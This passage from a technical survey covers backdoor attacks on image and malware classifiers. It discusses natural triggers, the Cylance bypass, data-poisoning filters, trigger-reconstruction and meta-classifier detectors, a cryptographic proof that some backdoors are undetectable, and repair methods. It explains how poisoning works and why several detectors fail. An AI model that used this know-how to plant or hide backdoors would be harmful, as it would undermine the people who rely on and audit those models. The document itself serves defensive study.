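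They examined traffic-sign classifiers from the programme's eleventh round. For each clean or poisoned model, they searched for patches that would make it consistently misclassify one sign as another. They tried three patch sizes, placed each patch either on the sign or in a corner of the picture, and repeated every search from five random starting points. Large corner patches worked on both clean and poisoned models, probably because the models treated the patch as the main sign.

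Small patches on the sign are a fairer comparison with the planted triggers, many of which took that form. On the poisoned models, some searches for such patches rediscovered the planted trigger. Among small patches with an ASR above 80% that started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. Excluding these rediscoveries, clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable, and no small patch on the sign exceeded an ASR of 80%, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs generally did worse than the optimised patches, so covering part of the sign is not usually enough.

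Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities were weaker than planted backdoors and did not seem to distort the programme's scores. Tao and colleagues' patch, with its success rate of almost 94%, doesn't contradict this, because they searched ordinary downloaded models, whereas the models in round eleven had been trained against adversarial changes at varying strengths. A clean-model baseline from one collection of models is therefore a poor guide to another.

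Estimates of how common natural backdoors are can differ widely, even for the same round. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports them in up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round and attributes many false positives to them. Reese and colleagues found that only two of that round's 72 clean test models were misjudged by at least half of the teams, although the share was 4% to 14% in most other rounds. The two counts measure different things, because a clean model can contain a trigger that one scanner finds without misleading most teams' best detectors.

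### Shortcuts in the training data

Many natural triggers probably come from shortcuts, which are features that correlate with a label in the training data but don't define it. Khaddaj and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, where adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make a classifier label it "tennis ball". Earlier researchers found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures of other things makes them more likely to be classified as deer.

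An attacker can plant a trigger that looks just like a shortcut. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet. After training, adding a hat to a picture from another class pushed the classifier towards "cat". The altered training pictures were still correctly labelled, and a collection of photographs could easily contain some cats in hats. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. If they are right, every defence must rely on such assumptions.

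The argument is convincing for a defender who has only the data, but weaker for one who also knows where the data came from. If all the pictures of cats in hats came from one new contributor in the same week, that is evidence of tampering that isn't in the pictures themselves.

Measuring how much a trigger depends on particular training samples doesn't show whether someone planted it either. Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, gave them all the same label, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the set. The more marked pictures a model had seen, the more strongly it gave that label to other marked pictures, while its output on unmarked pictures stayed the same. They define a feature's strength as the gain in output from one more training example with that feature, g(k + 1) − g(k). This measure can identify the samples that make a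 trigger work, but not who supplied them. Removing the antlered deer from CIFAR-10 would presumably weaken the antlers as a trigger too.

Reese and colleagues propose a measure for shortcuts that doesn't depend on poisoning. They imagine a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility and has learned that playing fields mean schools. An army that knew this could build a football pitch on its base. To measure the effect, they compare the model's error rate with and without the pitch, for bases only:

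effect = E[M | Z = z, Y = y] − E[M | Z = z′, Y = y]

M is 1 if the model makes a mistake and 0 otherwise. Y is the true class, here a base, and Z is an attribute that changes from z′ (no pitch) to z (pitch). This formula compares one model's mistakes on inputs with and without the attribute, whereas the excess over the clean-model baseline compares two models on the same triggered inputs. A planted backdoor should score high on both, but a natural one scores high only on this formula, and the EMBER trigger does so even before any poisoning.

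The word "natural" can also describe an everyday object that an attacker uses as a planted trigger. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched ImageNet and Open Images, another large picture collection, for objects that often appear alongside many others, such as jeans or chairs. They gave pictures containing such an object a false label, so that a model trained on them would learn the object as a trigger. When poisoned pictures made up 20% of the Open Images training data, the trigger worked 68% of the time, compared with 0% without the relabelling. This shows that a trigger can be an ordinary object in an unedited photograph, but it is not evidence that clean models contain natural backdoors. These were dirty-label backdoors, and the trigger had no effect on the clean model.

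### A shortcut in a deployed malware detector

In July 2019 two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product based on machine learning. By studying the finished product, without touching its training data, they found that the classifier gave too much weight to certain harmless content. Adding that content to a malicious file could change the file's score enough to avoid detection. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the method worked on all of the top ten malware samples for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

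If those figures are right, the added content succeeded about as often as many planted triggers, and all of that success counts towards the clean-model baseline. BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, disputed that the bypass was universal, saying that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The disagreement is partly about whether f in the ASR formula stands for the classifier or the whole product. An attacker has to get past the whole product, so a success rate against the classifier alone may overstate the danger to customers.

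The company still treated the flaw as a security problem. Jonathan Spring wrote in a note for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes information on software flaws, that Cylance learned of it on 18 July and patched it on 21 July. BlackBerry said that day that the fix was in place for scoring in the cloud and that an update for customers' computers was due within days. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also warned in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) that a remote attacker could bypass the product's detection.

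### When the origin still matters

Tao and colleagues argue that natural and planted backdoors are equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit both. This is surely right for an operator whose detector has let malware through, since the damage is the same whether the weakness came from a poisoned file or from an accident of the training data. A run-time defence that stops only planted triggers would leave customers exposed to natural ones. Tao and colleagues also found that retraining models on the triggers they had discovered could remove the weaknesses while lowering accuracy by less than 2%, and this doesn't require knowing where a trigger came from.

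A backdoor's origin does matter when the operator decides what to repair. Suppose a firm finds the poisoned samples in its EMBER training set, deletes them and trains again. The planted backdoor is gone, but the same trigger still gets about 70% of malware through. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data, so an operator who retrains on the same data will probably get similar weaknesses again. A planted backdoor calls for a different response, including finding out who supplied the samples or model and what else they supplied.

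It can also affect who can use the weakness. Anyone with enough access to a model can search it for natural triggers, as the Skylight researchers did with Cylance's product. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that work only for someone who holds a secret key. These backdoors also need a much smaller change to the input, of the order of d^ε for some small ε, compared with √d for natural weaknesses, where d is the number of values in the input. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √d is about 55 and d^0.1 is about 2, although results of this kind ignore constant factors. Searching for natural triggers would not reliably find such a backdoor. Simpler planted triggers are easier for others to find, and Reese and colleagues rediscovered several by ordinary optimisation.

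Finally, a tester has to decide what a detector is supposed to find. If a scanner flags a clean model because the scanner found a trigger that works, a test for tampering counts the flag as a false positive. The warning may still be useful to a buyer who wants to know whether the model is safe to use, but it isn't proof that the supplier sabotaged the model.

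## Detecting poisoned samples, backdoored models and triggered inputs

Papers on backdoors use "detection" for three tasks: finding the poisoned samples in a training set, deciding whether a trained model contains a backdoor, and deciding whether a new input carries a trigger. Scores for these tasks are not comparable. A filter that misses 30 poisoned files among hundreds of thousands may have achieved nothing, because Tian and colleagues needed only 30 to create a working backdoor on EMBER. By contrast, a run-time check that misses 5% of triggered inputs still stops 19 out of 20 attacks.

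### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each item a score and flag the items that score above a threshold. Suppose a detector checks 10 triggered inputs and 100 clean ones, and flags 8 of the triggered inputs and 10 of the clean ones. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad items it flags, here 8/10 or 80%. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of good items it flags, here 10/100 or 10%. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, here 8/18 or 44%. Precision also depends on how rare triggers are. If there were 10,000 clean inputs and still 10 triggered ones, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision below 1%.

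All three numbers change with the threshold, so many researchers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a detector gives a random bad item a higher score than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and differ greatly in use. Suppose two detectors each score 100 clean inputs and ten triggered ones. Detector A ranks ten odd but clean inputs highest, then the ten triggered inputs, then the other 90 clean ones. Every triggered input outranks 90 of the 100 clean ones, so the AUROC is 0.90. Detector B ranks eight triggered inputs above all the clean ones and the other two halfway down the clean ones, so its AUROC is (8 × 100 + 2 × 50) / 1,000, which is also 0.90.

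| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TPR at an FPR of 5% | 0% | 80% |
| TPR at an FPR of 10% | 100% | 80% |

An operator who can accept false alarms on at most 5% of clean inputs would catch no attacks with detector A and most attacks with detector B. The AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates too high for practical use.

### Filtering a training set

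For training samples, the useful measures are the share of the poison that a filter finds and the share of good data it throws away. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter based on how a network represents its training data. A network that has learned a backdoor relies heavily on the trigger, so inside the network the poisoned pictures should lie some way from the clean pictures with the same label. The method has five steps:

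1. Train a network on the whole untrusted training set.
2. For each label, record the representation R(x) of every sample x with that label, meaning the list of numbers that one of the network's later layers produces.
3. Subtract the average representation R̄ and find the direction v along which the remaining differences vary most.
4. Give each sample the outlier score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have poisoned, and train a new network on the rest.

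Tran and colleagues also prove when this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class and Δ the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned representation. The spread of the whole class, written as a covariance matrix, is then

Σ = (1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_poison + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ

The last term is extra spread along the line between the two averages. If it is large enough, v has to point roughly along that line, and the poisoned samples get high scores. It suffices that

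‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. When 5% of a class is poisoned, the averages must lie about 11σ apart. At 0.01%, the share of harmless files that Tian and colleagues altered on EMBER, the distance is about 245σ. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary and the condition is sufficient, not necessary, but the formula does suggest that rare poison is harder to find.

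On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to a class of 5,000, with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In nine of the 16 runs in their main results, the filter removed every poisoned picture. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% on a clean model. After another run the success rate was 8.3%, but the same trigger reached 8.0% on a clean model, so the result does not indicate a partial failure.

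The filter discards more clean data than these results might suggest. If the attacker could have poisoned 250 pictures, the filter removes 375 from every class, because the defender does not know which class is the target. Over ten classes it removes 3,750 pictures, of which at least 3,500 are clean, so its precision is at most 6.7%. Losing these clean pictures, 7% of the training set, is tolerable for CIFAR-10, where the retrained networks were about as accurate as before.

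*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for finding poisoned training samples. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, records the activity of its last hidden layer for each sample, and compresses each record to ten numbers. A standard clustering method then splits every class into two groups, whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a further test to decide whether one group is suspicious.

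Chen and colleagues tried three such tests. The simplest compares the sizes of the groups, since clean classes tended to split fairly evenly (70 to 30 at worst) while poisoned ones split into a large group and a small one. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups describe the data. The most reliable trains a new network without the suspect group, then uses that network to classify the group. The network mostly gives poisoned samples the label of the class they originally came from. In the stop-sign attack, for example, it would classify pictures labelled "speed limit" as stop signs.

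On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering put 99.97% of samples in the correct group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On traffic signs it made no mistakes. It also worked on a class that deliberately combined sevens, eights and nines. In all these tests the attacker had poisoned around 10% of the target class or more, far above the rates in the malware attacks. A less conspicuous trigger can also defeat the method. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clean and poisoned samples do not separate well when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel.

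Chen and colleagues attribute their success to the changed labels. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" still looks like a stop sign, and the network has to keep the two kinds of sign apart to classify clean pictures correctly. Clean-label poisoned pictures, by contrast, resemble only the class they are labelled with. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of Spectral Signatures on such an attack. The filter picked out about 135 of 800 pictures, 100 of which were poisoned. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned pictures, although the experimenters had specified which class to search. A random selection of 135 pictures would have included about 17 poisoned ones.

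### The same filters on malware

This weakness matters more for software, because malware attackers almost always have to leave labels correct. Severi and colleagues adapted both image filters to EMBER. Decision trees have no layers to supply representations, so they computed Spectral Signatures directly on the values of the 32 most important features. They also used these values for the second filter, but replaced its clustering step with HDBSCAN, which looks for any number of dense groups. They tried Isolation Forest as well. The table shows how much of the poison each filter found and how many of roughly 300,000 harmless training files it discarded. In these tests, the classifier was an ensemble of decision trees and the trigger used the 17 editable features.

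| Filter | Independent trigger: poison found | Good files lost | Combined trigger: poison found | Good files lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 961 of 6,000 (16%) | 44,999 (15%) | 328 of 6,000 (5%) | 45,000 (15%) |
| HDBSCAN | 3,372 (56%) | 93,430 (31%) | 1,607 (27%) | 115,282 (38%) |
| Isolation Forest | 6,000 (100%) | 11,480 (4%) | 204 (3%) | 8,927 (3%) |

A filter that discards 15% of the files at random would find about 15% of the poison. Spectral Signatures did hardly better than that on the independent trigger and worse on the combined one. On a neural network, it found 904 to 906 poisoned files in every version of the attack, when chance alone would find about 900. The original method uses a network's representations, so these results are weak evidence about how well it works. But they show that the method's statistics are not enough without a representation that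 amplifies the trigger.

The HDBSCAN filter relied on files with the same trigger forming a tight cluster. However, harmless software also forms many tight clusters, and the filter could not distinguish these from the poisoned files. With the combined trigger, it discarded a larger share of the clean files than of the poisoned ones.

Isolation Forest's success against the independent trigger depended on choosing the right features. When Severi and colleagues ran it on the full feature set, it found about 1% of the poisoned samples in EMBER, none in Drebin and 12.5% in the PDF files. The defender therefore has to guess correctly that the attacker will use the features that matter most to the classifier.

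The number of poisoned files removed also does not predict whether the backdoor survives. In the neural network, Spectral Signatures removed only 904 of the 6,000 combined-trigger files, yet the retrained model caught 97% of triggered malware, up from 85%. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of this, so it would be rash to count the result as a success for the filter. Still, a paper that reports only the number of poisoned files removed leaves out whether the backdoor survives, which a defender needs to know.

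Yang and colleagues ran Activation Clustering itself, with the original code, against Jigsaw Puzzle. Their classifier was a neural network, so the method had real activations to work with. The code treats a class as poisoned if the smaller group holds less than 35% of it. In every run the malware class split 4 to 96 and looked poisoned, although the attack had not touched it. The harmless class, which did contain poison, gave no consistent signal:

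| Protected family | Smaller group in the harmless class, clean model | Smaller group, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 43% | 30% |
| Leadbolt | 31% | 26% |
| Tencentprotect | 32% | 44% |

A defender using the 35% rule would flag two of the three clean models and clear one of the poisoned ones. Activation Clustering assumes that clean samples of one class don't divide strongly into groups. This is roughly true of pictures of a speed-limit sign but wrong for "malware", a class with 400 families in this dataset. The poison was also a tiny part of the harmless class, so even a perfect split would have put almost everything in one group.

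Tian and colleagues tested eight defences against their sparse-feature attack, including two data filters, Isolation Forest and Activation Clustering. On EMBER, Isolation Forest found none of the 30 poisoned files and discarded 6,839 good ones, while Activation Clustering found two and discarded 39,343 good ones. Neither filter found any of the 100 poisoned Android apps. After Tian and colleagues merged the rare feature values, Isolation Forest found 1,862 of 2,000 poisoned EMBER files, but it also discarded 206,043 good files, more than two thirds of the harmless training data.

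Four of the eight defences change the training, the model or its inputs instead of looking for poison. Removing sensitive neurons and training on adversarial examples had almost no effect. An autoencoder replaces a file's features with an approximate reconstruction. This helped the Android classifier, which then caught 45% of triggered malware, but it did not help on EMBER. Only training with clipped and noisy updates stopped the backdoor on both datasets, but it cut clean accuracy on EMBER from 99.3% to about 86%. The remaining two defences, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, examine the finished model.

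More recent work, including the 2026 experiments by Utomo and colleagues, has not changed this picture much. Researchers have also applied Spectral Signatures to networks that process source code, where *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks with a 100% success rate at a poisoning rate of only 1%. Results for source-code models do not carry over directly to malware classifiers. For images, Abbasi and colleagues concluded in 2025 that representation-based filters work against many patch attacks with changed labels. These filters cannot help when an attacker alters the model's parameters directly, since the training data may then contain no poison.

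### Searching a model for its trigger

A buyer who has only a finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut: a small pattern is enough to move any picture into the target class, whereas moving every picture into an ordinary class takes a much larger change. For each possible target label t, their method searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ that minimise

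L( f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ), t ) + λ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean pictures x. The mask says how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The loss L is small when the model assigns the changed pictures to class t, and ‖m‖₁, the sum of the mask's values, is the size of the trigger. The method adjusts the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures end up in class t.

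The search produces one trigger for each label. To decide whether any of them is suspiciously small, the method computes an anomaly index:

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the trigger sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the median trigger covers 100 pixels, the MAD is 15 and one label's trigger covers only 20 pixels. That label's index is (100 − 20)/(1.4826 × 15), or about 3.6. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

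Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and a clean version of each. All the backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The index separated the two groups perfectly, but the sample was very small. A detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all six. The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels in one of the backdoored face-recognition models, so it was less precise at identifying the targeted label than at detecting a backdoor.

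The reconstructed trigger can look very different from the real one. On digits, it was slightly smaller than the attacker's white square and in the same corner, but in a face-recognition model with a square trigger of 3,481 pixels, the search found a pattern of size 311 elsewhere in the image. This pattern worked because the model responded to more patterns than the attacker had intended. The mismatch is harmless for detection, and even helpful, but a defender who used the pattern to identify triggered inputs would have to be more careful.

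Neural Cleanse relies on a small trigger that works on nearly every input, and on having enough unaffected labels for comparison. WaNet evades it by warping the whole image. The comparison fails for a malware classifier because there are only two labels. The median of two trigger sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, and the median absolute deviation equals that distance. Both labels therefore always have an anomaly index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the triggers is. This is below the test's threshold, so the original test can never flag a two-class model.

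Yang and colleagues changed the search so that it could only add features to an app, then compared trigger sizes between clean and backdoored models. A trigger for "harmless" needed 21 features in the clean models and 28, 20 and 22 in the three models with a Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor. A trigger for "malicious", which no attacker had planted, needed only six to eight in either kind of model. Natural triggers probably explain this, since they can produce a label with fewer features than the planted trigger.

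Tian and colleagues found the same thing in their work on attacks. Neural Cleanse reconstructed a 37-feature trigger on EMBER and a four-feature trigger on Android, but neither contained any of the 16 features in the real trigger. After they merged rare values on EMBER, Neural Cleanse recovered six of the 16 features and added three wrong ones. Evidently, the sparse regions had contained many other feature combinations that produced the same label.

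### Training a detector on other models

MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), which Xu and colleagues published in 2021, detects backdoored models from their outputs, without searching for a trigger. The defender trains many small stand-ins, called shadow models, half of them clean and half with randomly chosen backdoors. Each shadow model classifies the same set of queries, and a meta-classifier learns from the outputs to tell clean models from backdoored ones. In a version called query tuning, training also adjusts the queries to make the models easier to distinguish. To judge a new model, the defender runs the queries through it and passes the outputs to the meta-classifier.

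Each model gets a single score, so a test needs many models. For EMBER, Yang and colleagues trained 2,304 clean and 2,304 backdoored shadow models on 2% of the training data, then tested the detector on 128 clean and 128 backdoored models. The table shows the average AUROC with query tuning, along with Tian and colleagues' results from the same procedure.

| Backdoor | Data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
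| Explanation-guided attack, combined form | EMBER | 0.919 |
| Ordinary trigger for all malware | AndroZoo | 0.960 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, three families, feature space | AndroZoo | 0.518 to 0.545 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, three families, problem space | AndroZoo | 0.514 to 0.524 |
| Sparse-feature attack | EMBER | 0.837 |
| Sparse-feature attack | Android apps | 0.526 |

Without query tuning, MNTD's AUROC was 0.800 for the explanation-guided attack and at most 0.557 for Jigsaw Puzzle in feature space. Jigsaw Puzzle's AUROC of about 0.53 is better compared with the 0.960 for the ordinary Android backdoor than with the 0.919. The 0.919 comes from Windows files and a poisoning rate of 4%, while Jigsaw Puzzle's rate was 0.1% to 0.2%. In either comparison, MNTD detected the other backdoor well but did little better than chance against Jigsaw Puzzle.

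The meta-classifier can detect a backdoor only if it was trained on random backdoors with similar effects. On EMBER, the defender knew which 35 features an attacker could edit, so the random triggers overlapped with the real ones. For the ordinary Android backdoor, the defender drew random triggers from the most harmless-looking features, the same kind the attacker had used. By contrast, the Android attack by Tian and colleagues could use more than 900 features and avoided the most harmless-looking ones.

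Yang and colleagues gave MNTD the exact list of 2,171 features for which the Jigsaw Puzzle attacker had code, but MNTD's AUROC stayed between 0.476 and 0.515, which is close to chance. The shadow models had backdoors that worked for all malware, whereas the real backdoor worked mainly for a single family. A random query is unlikely to resemble that family closely enough to reveal the backdoor.

In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023) tested MNTD on MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes. Their attack uses a latent trigger, a pattern in the network's internal features that many different byte sequences can produce. They trained 400 shadow models, half of them with backdoors, and MNTD did no better than guessing. D'Onghia and colleagues suspect that it failed because the shadow models had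 learned only fixed strings of bytes. They suggest planting random triggers in the internal features instead, but did not test this. The shadow models also had poisoning rates of 5% to 50%, whereas the attack worked at 0.1%, so the detector may have learned to recognise much cruder backdoors.

None of these experiments reports a true-positive rate for detecting backdoored models at a low false-positive rate. In a test with 128 clean models, a single false alarm gives a measured false-positive rate of 0.8%, so supporting a claim of 0.1% would require far more clean models. An AUROC of 0.919 is good evidence that MNTD detects some trace of the explanation-guided attack, but a buyer can't tell from it how many clean models the detector would reject at a threshold that catches most of the backdoored ones.

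### Checking inputs as they arrive

The natural measure of a run-time detector is the share of triggered inputs it misses at a fixed false-alarm rate, because the operator usually decides first how many clean inputs the system may block. STRIP (Gao et al., 2019) blends each incoming image with many clean ones and classifies the mixtures. If the incoming image is clean, the labels should be varied and uncertain. If it carries a trigger that survives the blending, nearly every mixture should get the attacker's label.

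The detector measures uncertainty by entropy, averaged over N mixtures:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

Here pₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for mixture n. For a two-class model, H is about 0.08 if the model is 99% sure of each mixture, and 1 if it gives both classes equal probability every time. STRIP flags inputs with low entropy. It chooses the threshold from clean inputs alone, so the operator can set the expected false-positive rate in advance without having seen a trigger.

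Yang and colleagues applied STRIP to their Android classifier, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered apps. They made 100 mixtures for each app, adding the feature lists of two apps to make each mixture.

| Backdoor | AUROC | Triggered apps missed at an FPR of 3% | Missed at an FPR of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger for all malware | 0.801 | 97.0% | 33.5% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, Mobisec | 0.486 | 97.0% | 88.3% |
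| Jigsaw Puzzle, Leadbolt | 0.396 | 97.2% | 90.0% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, Tencentprotect | 0.472 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

At a false-positive rate of 3%, STRIP caught only 3% of apps triggered with the ordinary backdoor, as many as blocking 3% of all apps at random would catch. It did no better at that setting than it did against Jigsaw Puzzle for Mobisec, although its AUROC was 0.801 against the ordinary backdoor and 0.486 against Jigsaw Puzzle. The higher AUROC comes entirely from detection at higher false-positive rates. Blocking 15% of clean apps to stop two thirds of triggered ones would be unacceptable for most security products.

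The blending step is the defence's weak point when it is applied to malware. A blend of two photographs still contains recognisable parts of both, including a trigger patch in the corner. Adding two sparse lists of app features produces something unlike any real app, and the classifier may become uncertain even when the trigger is present. Having only two classes probably makes detection harder still, because most apps in the dataset are harmless and the classifier may confidently label a mixture of clean apps "harmless" without any trigger. Mixing can also obscure the family features that Jigsaw Puzzle's trigger depends on.

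Raw bytes have to be blended differently. D'Onghia and colleagues cut two files into short pieces, matched to the steps in which MalConv's first layer reads them, and picked one piece at random from each pair. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered files, the entropies differed somewhat, but not enough to tell the two kinds apart. They suggest that a large network like MalConv learns a backdoor only if the trigger changes much of the file. Random mixing discards about half of those changes and can disable the trigger. They propose blending the network's internal features instead of the bytes, which is also untested.

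Abbasi and colleagues describe newer run-time detectors for images. Some check whether a prediction stays consistent when the picture is corrupted in various ways, and others use statistical methods with a guaranteed limit on false positives. Such a limit would help an operator, but a detector can meet it by flagging almost nothing, so experiments still have to measure the share of triggered inputs it misses. Methods that expect a fixed pattern have particular trouble with triggers that vary from one picture to the next.

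### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The failures described so far don't show whether a better detector would succeed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any detector, provided certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most cryptographers believe.

Their strongest result concerns a training method called random Fourier features. The first layer of such a model consists of random numbers that training never changes, and only the part after it learns from data. A malicious trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden structure and then trains the rest honestly, on clean data. Whoever knows the hidden structure can change the model's answer by altering an input slightly. Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. The theorem says that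 for every efficient test D,

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

D outputs 1 if it classifies the model as backdoored, and it may inspect all the parameters and the training data. An algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some power of n, a number that sets the security level. The bound negl(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any power of n. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm solves continuous learning with errors, a problem about finding hidden structure in noisy data whose difficulty is based on that of standard lattice problems.

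When D is used as a detector, its output probabilities are its true-positive and false-positive rates. By the theorem, these rates are almost equal at every threshold, so the AUROC of any efficient detector is at most 0.5 plus a negligible amount. Training more shadow models or choosing better queries would not help.

A further result covers any classifier but assumes a defender with less access, who can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the model's answer if it does. If nobody can forge the signatures, the defender cannot efficiently find any input on which the altered and original models disagree. A buyer who can inspect the model's structure may well notice the extra component, so this theorem matters mainly to people who use a model over the internet.

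These results rule out a general test that can certify any model from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors. Ordinary backdoors may still be detectable. Neural Cleanse, for example, finds traces left by BadNets. The theorem about parameters has been proved only for models with a layer of fixed random numbers, not for the deep image networks or decision trees in the experiments above. The attacker must also control part of the training procedure, and someone who only submits files to a security firm does not choose the random numbers its software uses.

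The theorem about random features also concerns the model and doesn't guarantee that triggered inputs will look normal. A defender can also sometimes stop a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input, which can cancel the effect of a small change whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. The theorem therefore gives a firm that trains its own malware classifier little reason to accept a weak detector. MNTD and STRIP failed on malware because they relied on assumptions about triggers that didn't hold for the attacks, and the cryptography doesn't rule out a detector with better assumptions.

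## Removing a backdoor and scoring the repair

A buyer who can't tell whether a model contains a backdoor can still try to repair it. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) defines mitigation as removing the backdoor from a model while preserving its ability to classify clean inputs. The defender in this survey has the model's parameters and a small set of clean examples, but no triggered inputs.

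### Fine-tuning, pruning and unlearning

Nguyen and colleagues write the defender's goal as the attacker's training problem with one sign reversed. The quantity to minimise is

E[ L(f(x), y) ] − λ E[ L(f(φ(x)), τ(y)) ]

As before, φ adds the trigger and τ(y) is the label the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean inputs. The second term is subtracted, so the total also falls when the model stops giving triggered inputs the attacker's label, and λ weights this term. The defender can calculate the first term from clean examples but not the second, which depends on an unknown trigger. Repair methods differ mainly in how they compensate for not knowing the trigger.

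Fine-tuning continues the model's training on clean examples, in the hope that the backdoor fades when no new example reinforces it. Some versions first reset part of the network. Others use distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another on clean data. Pruning removes the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, such as those that stay inactive on clean pictures. Unlearning reconstructs a likely trigger, adds it to clean examples and trains the model to give them their correct labels, so its success is limited by the accuracy of the reconstruction.

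Clean examples do not always weaken a backdoor. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that occur in many ordinary pictures and changed the labels of training pictures that contained one. Because clean pictures contain the same pattern, distillation on clean data passed the backdoor to the new network, and the attack success rate stayed above 96%.

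### How PBP works

Nguyen and colleagues designed PBP (post-training backdoor purification) for malware classifiers. It combines fine-tuning with a form of unlearning that doesn't need a reconstructed trigger. The idea came from comparing neurons in clean and backdoored networks trained on EMBER. Adding the trigger to malware changed the responses of the neurons they examined little in the clean network but more in the backdoored one, where the difference grew from layer to layer.

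To find the neurons responsible without a trigger, PBP uses the network's batch normalisation layers. These rescale the values passing through the network and store a running mean and variance from training. The training data included the poisoned samples, so the stored statistics should contain a trace of them. The method has four steps:

1. Train a fresh network with random starting weights on the clean examples. Its loss has two parts, L_clean + α L_align. The first is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the sum, over all the batch normalisation layers, of the distances between the two networks' means and between their variances:

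   L_align = Σ ( ‖μ_suspect − μ_fresh‖ + ‖σ²_suspect − σ²_fresh‖ )

2. In each layer, select the neurons for which this loss has the largest gradient, by default the top 5%. Then discard the fresh network, because the defender has too little data to train a usable one.
3. Add random noise to all the parameters of the suspect model.
4. Fine-tune the noisy model on the clean examples. On alternate passes, reverse the updates of the selected neurons, so that training moves them away from their old role instead of back towards it.

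For a reversed pass, the update to the parameters θ is

θ ← θ − η m ⊙ ∂L/∂θ

where η is the learning rate and m is −1 for the selected neurons and +1 for all others. The ordinary passes in between repair the damage that the reversed ones do to clean accuracy.

Step 2 selects neurons indirectly, by how much they matter for imitating the suspect model, and these must include some that do legitimate work. The results with other settings fit this. When Nguyen and colleagues selected only 0.1% of the neurons, the backdoor survived, and when they selected 15%, clean accuracy fell. Adding more noise in step 3 lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. They also prove that the parameters converge if the learning rate is small enough, but a model can converge with its backdoor intact.

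A defender has to choose these settings without knowing the attack success rate, because measuring it requires the trigger. The published code is also worth checking for anyone rebuilding the method, because the conference slides and the paper differ on the selection score. In the slides, Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a Hessian trace, a measure of how sharply the loss curves, while the algorithm in the paper uses the size of the gradient.

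### Results on malware and pictures

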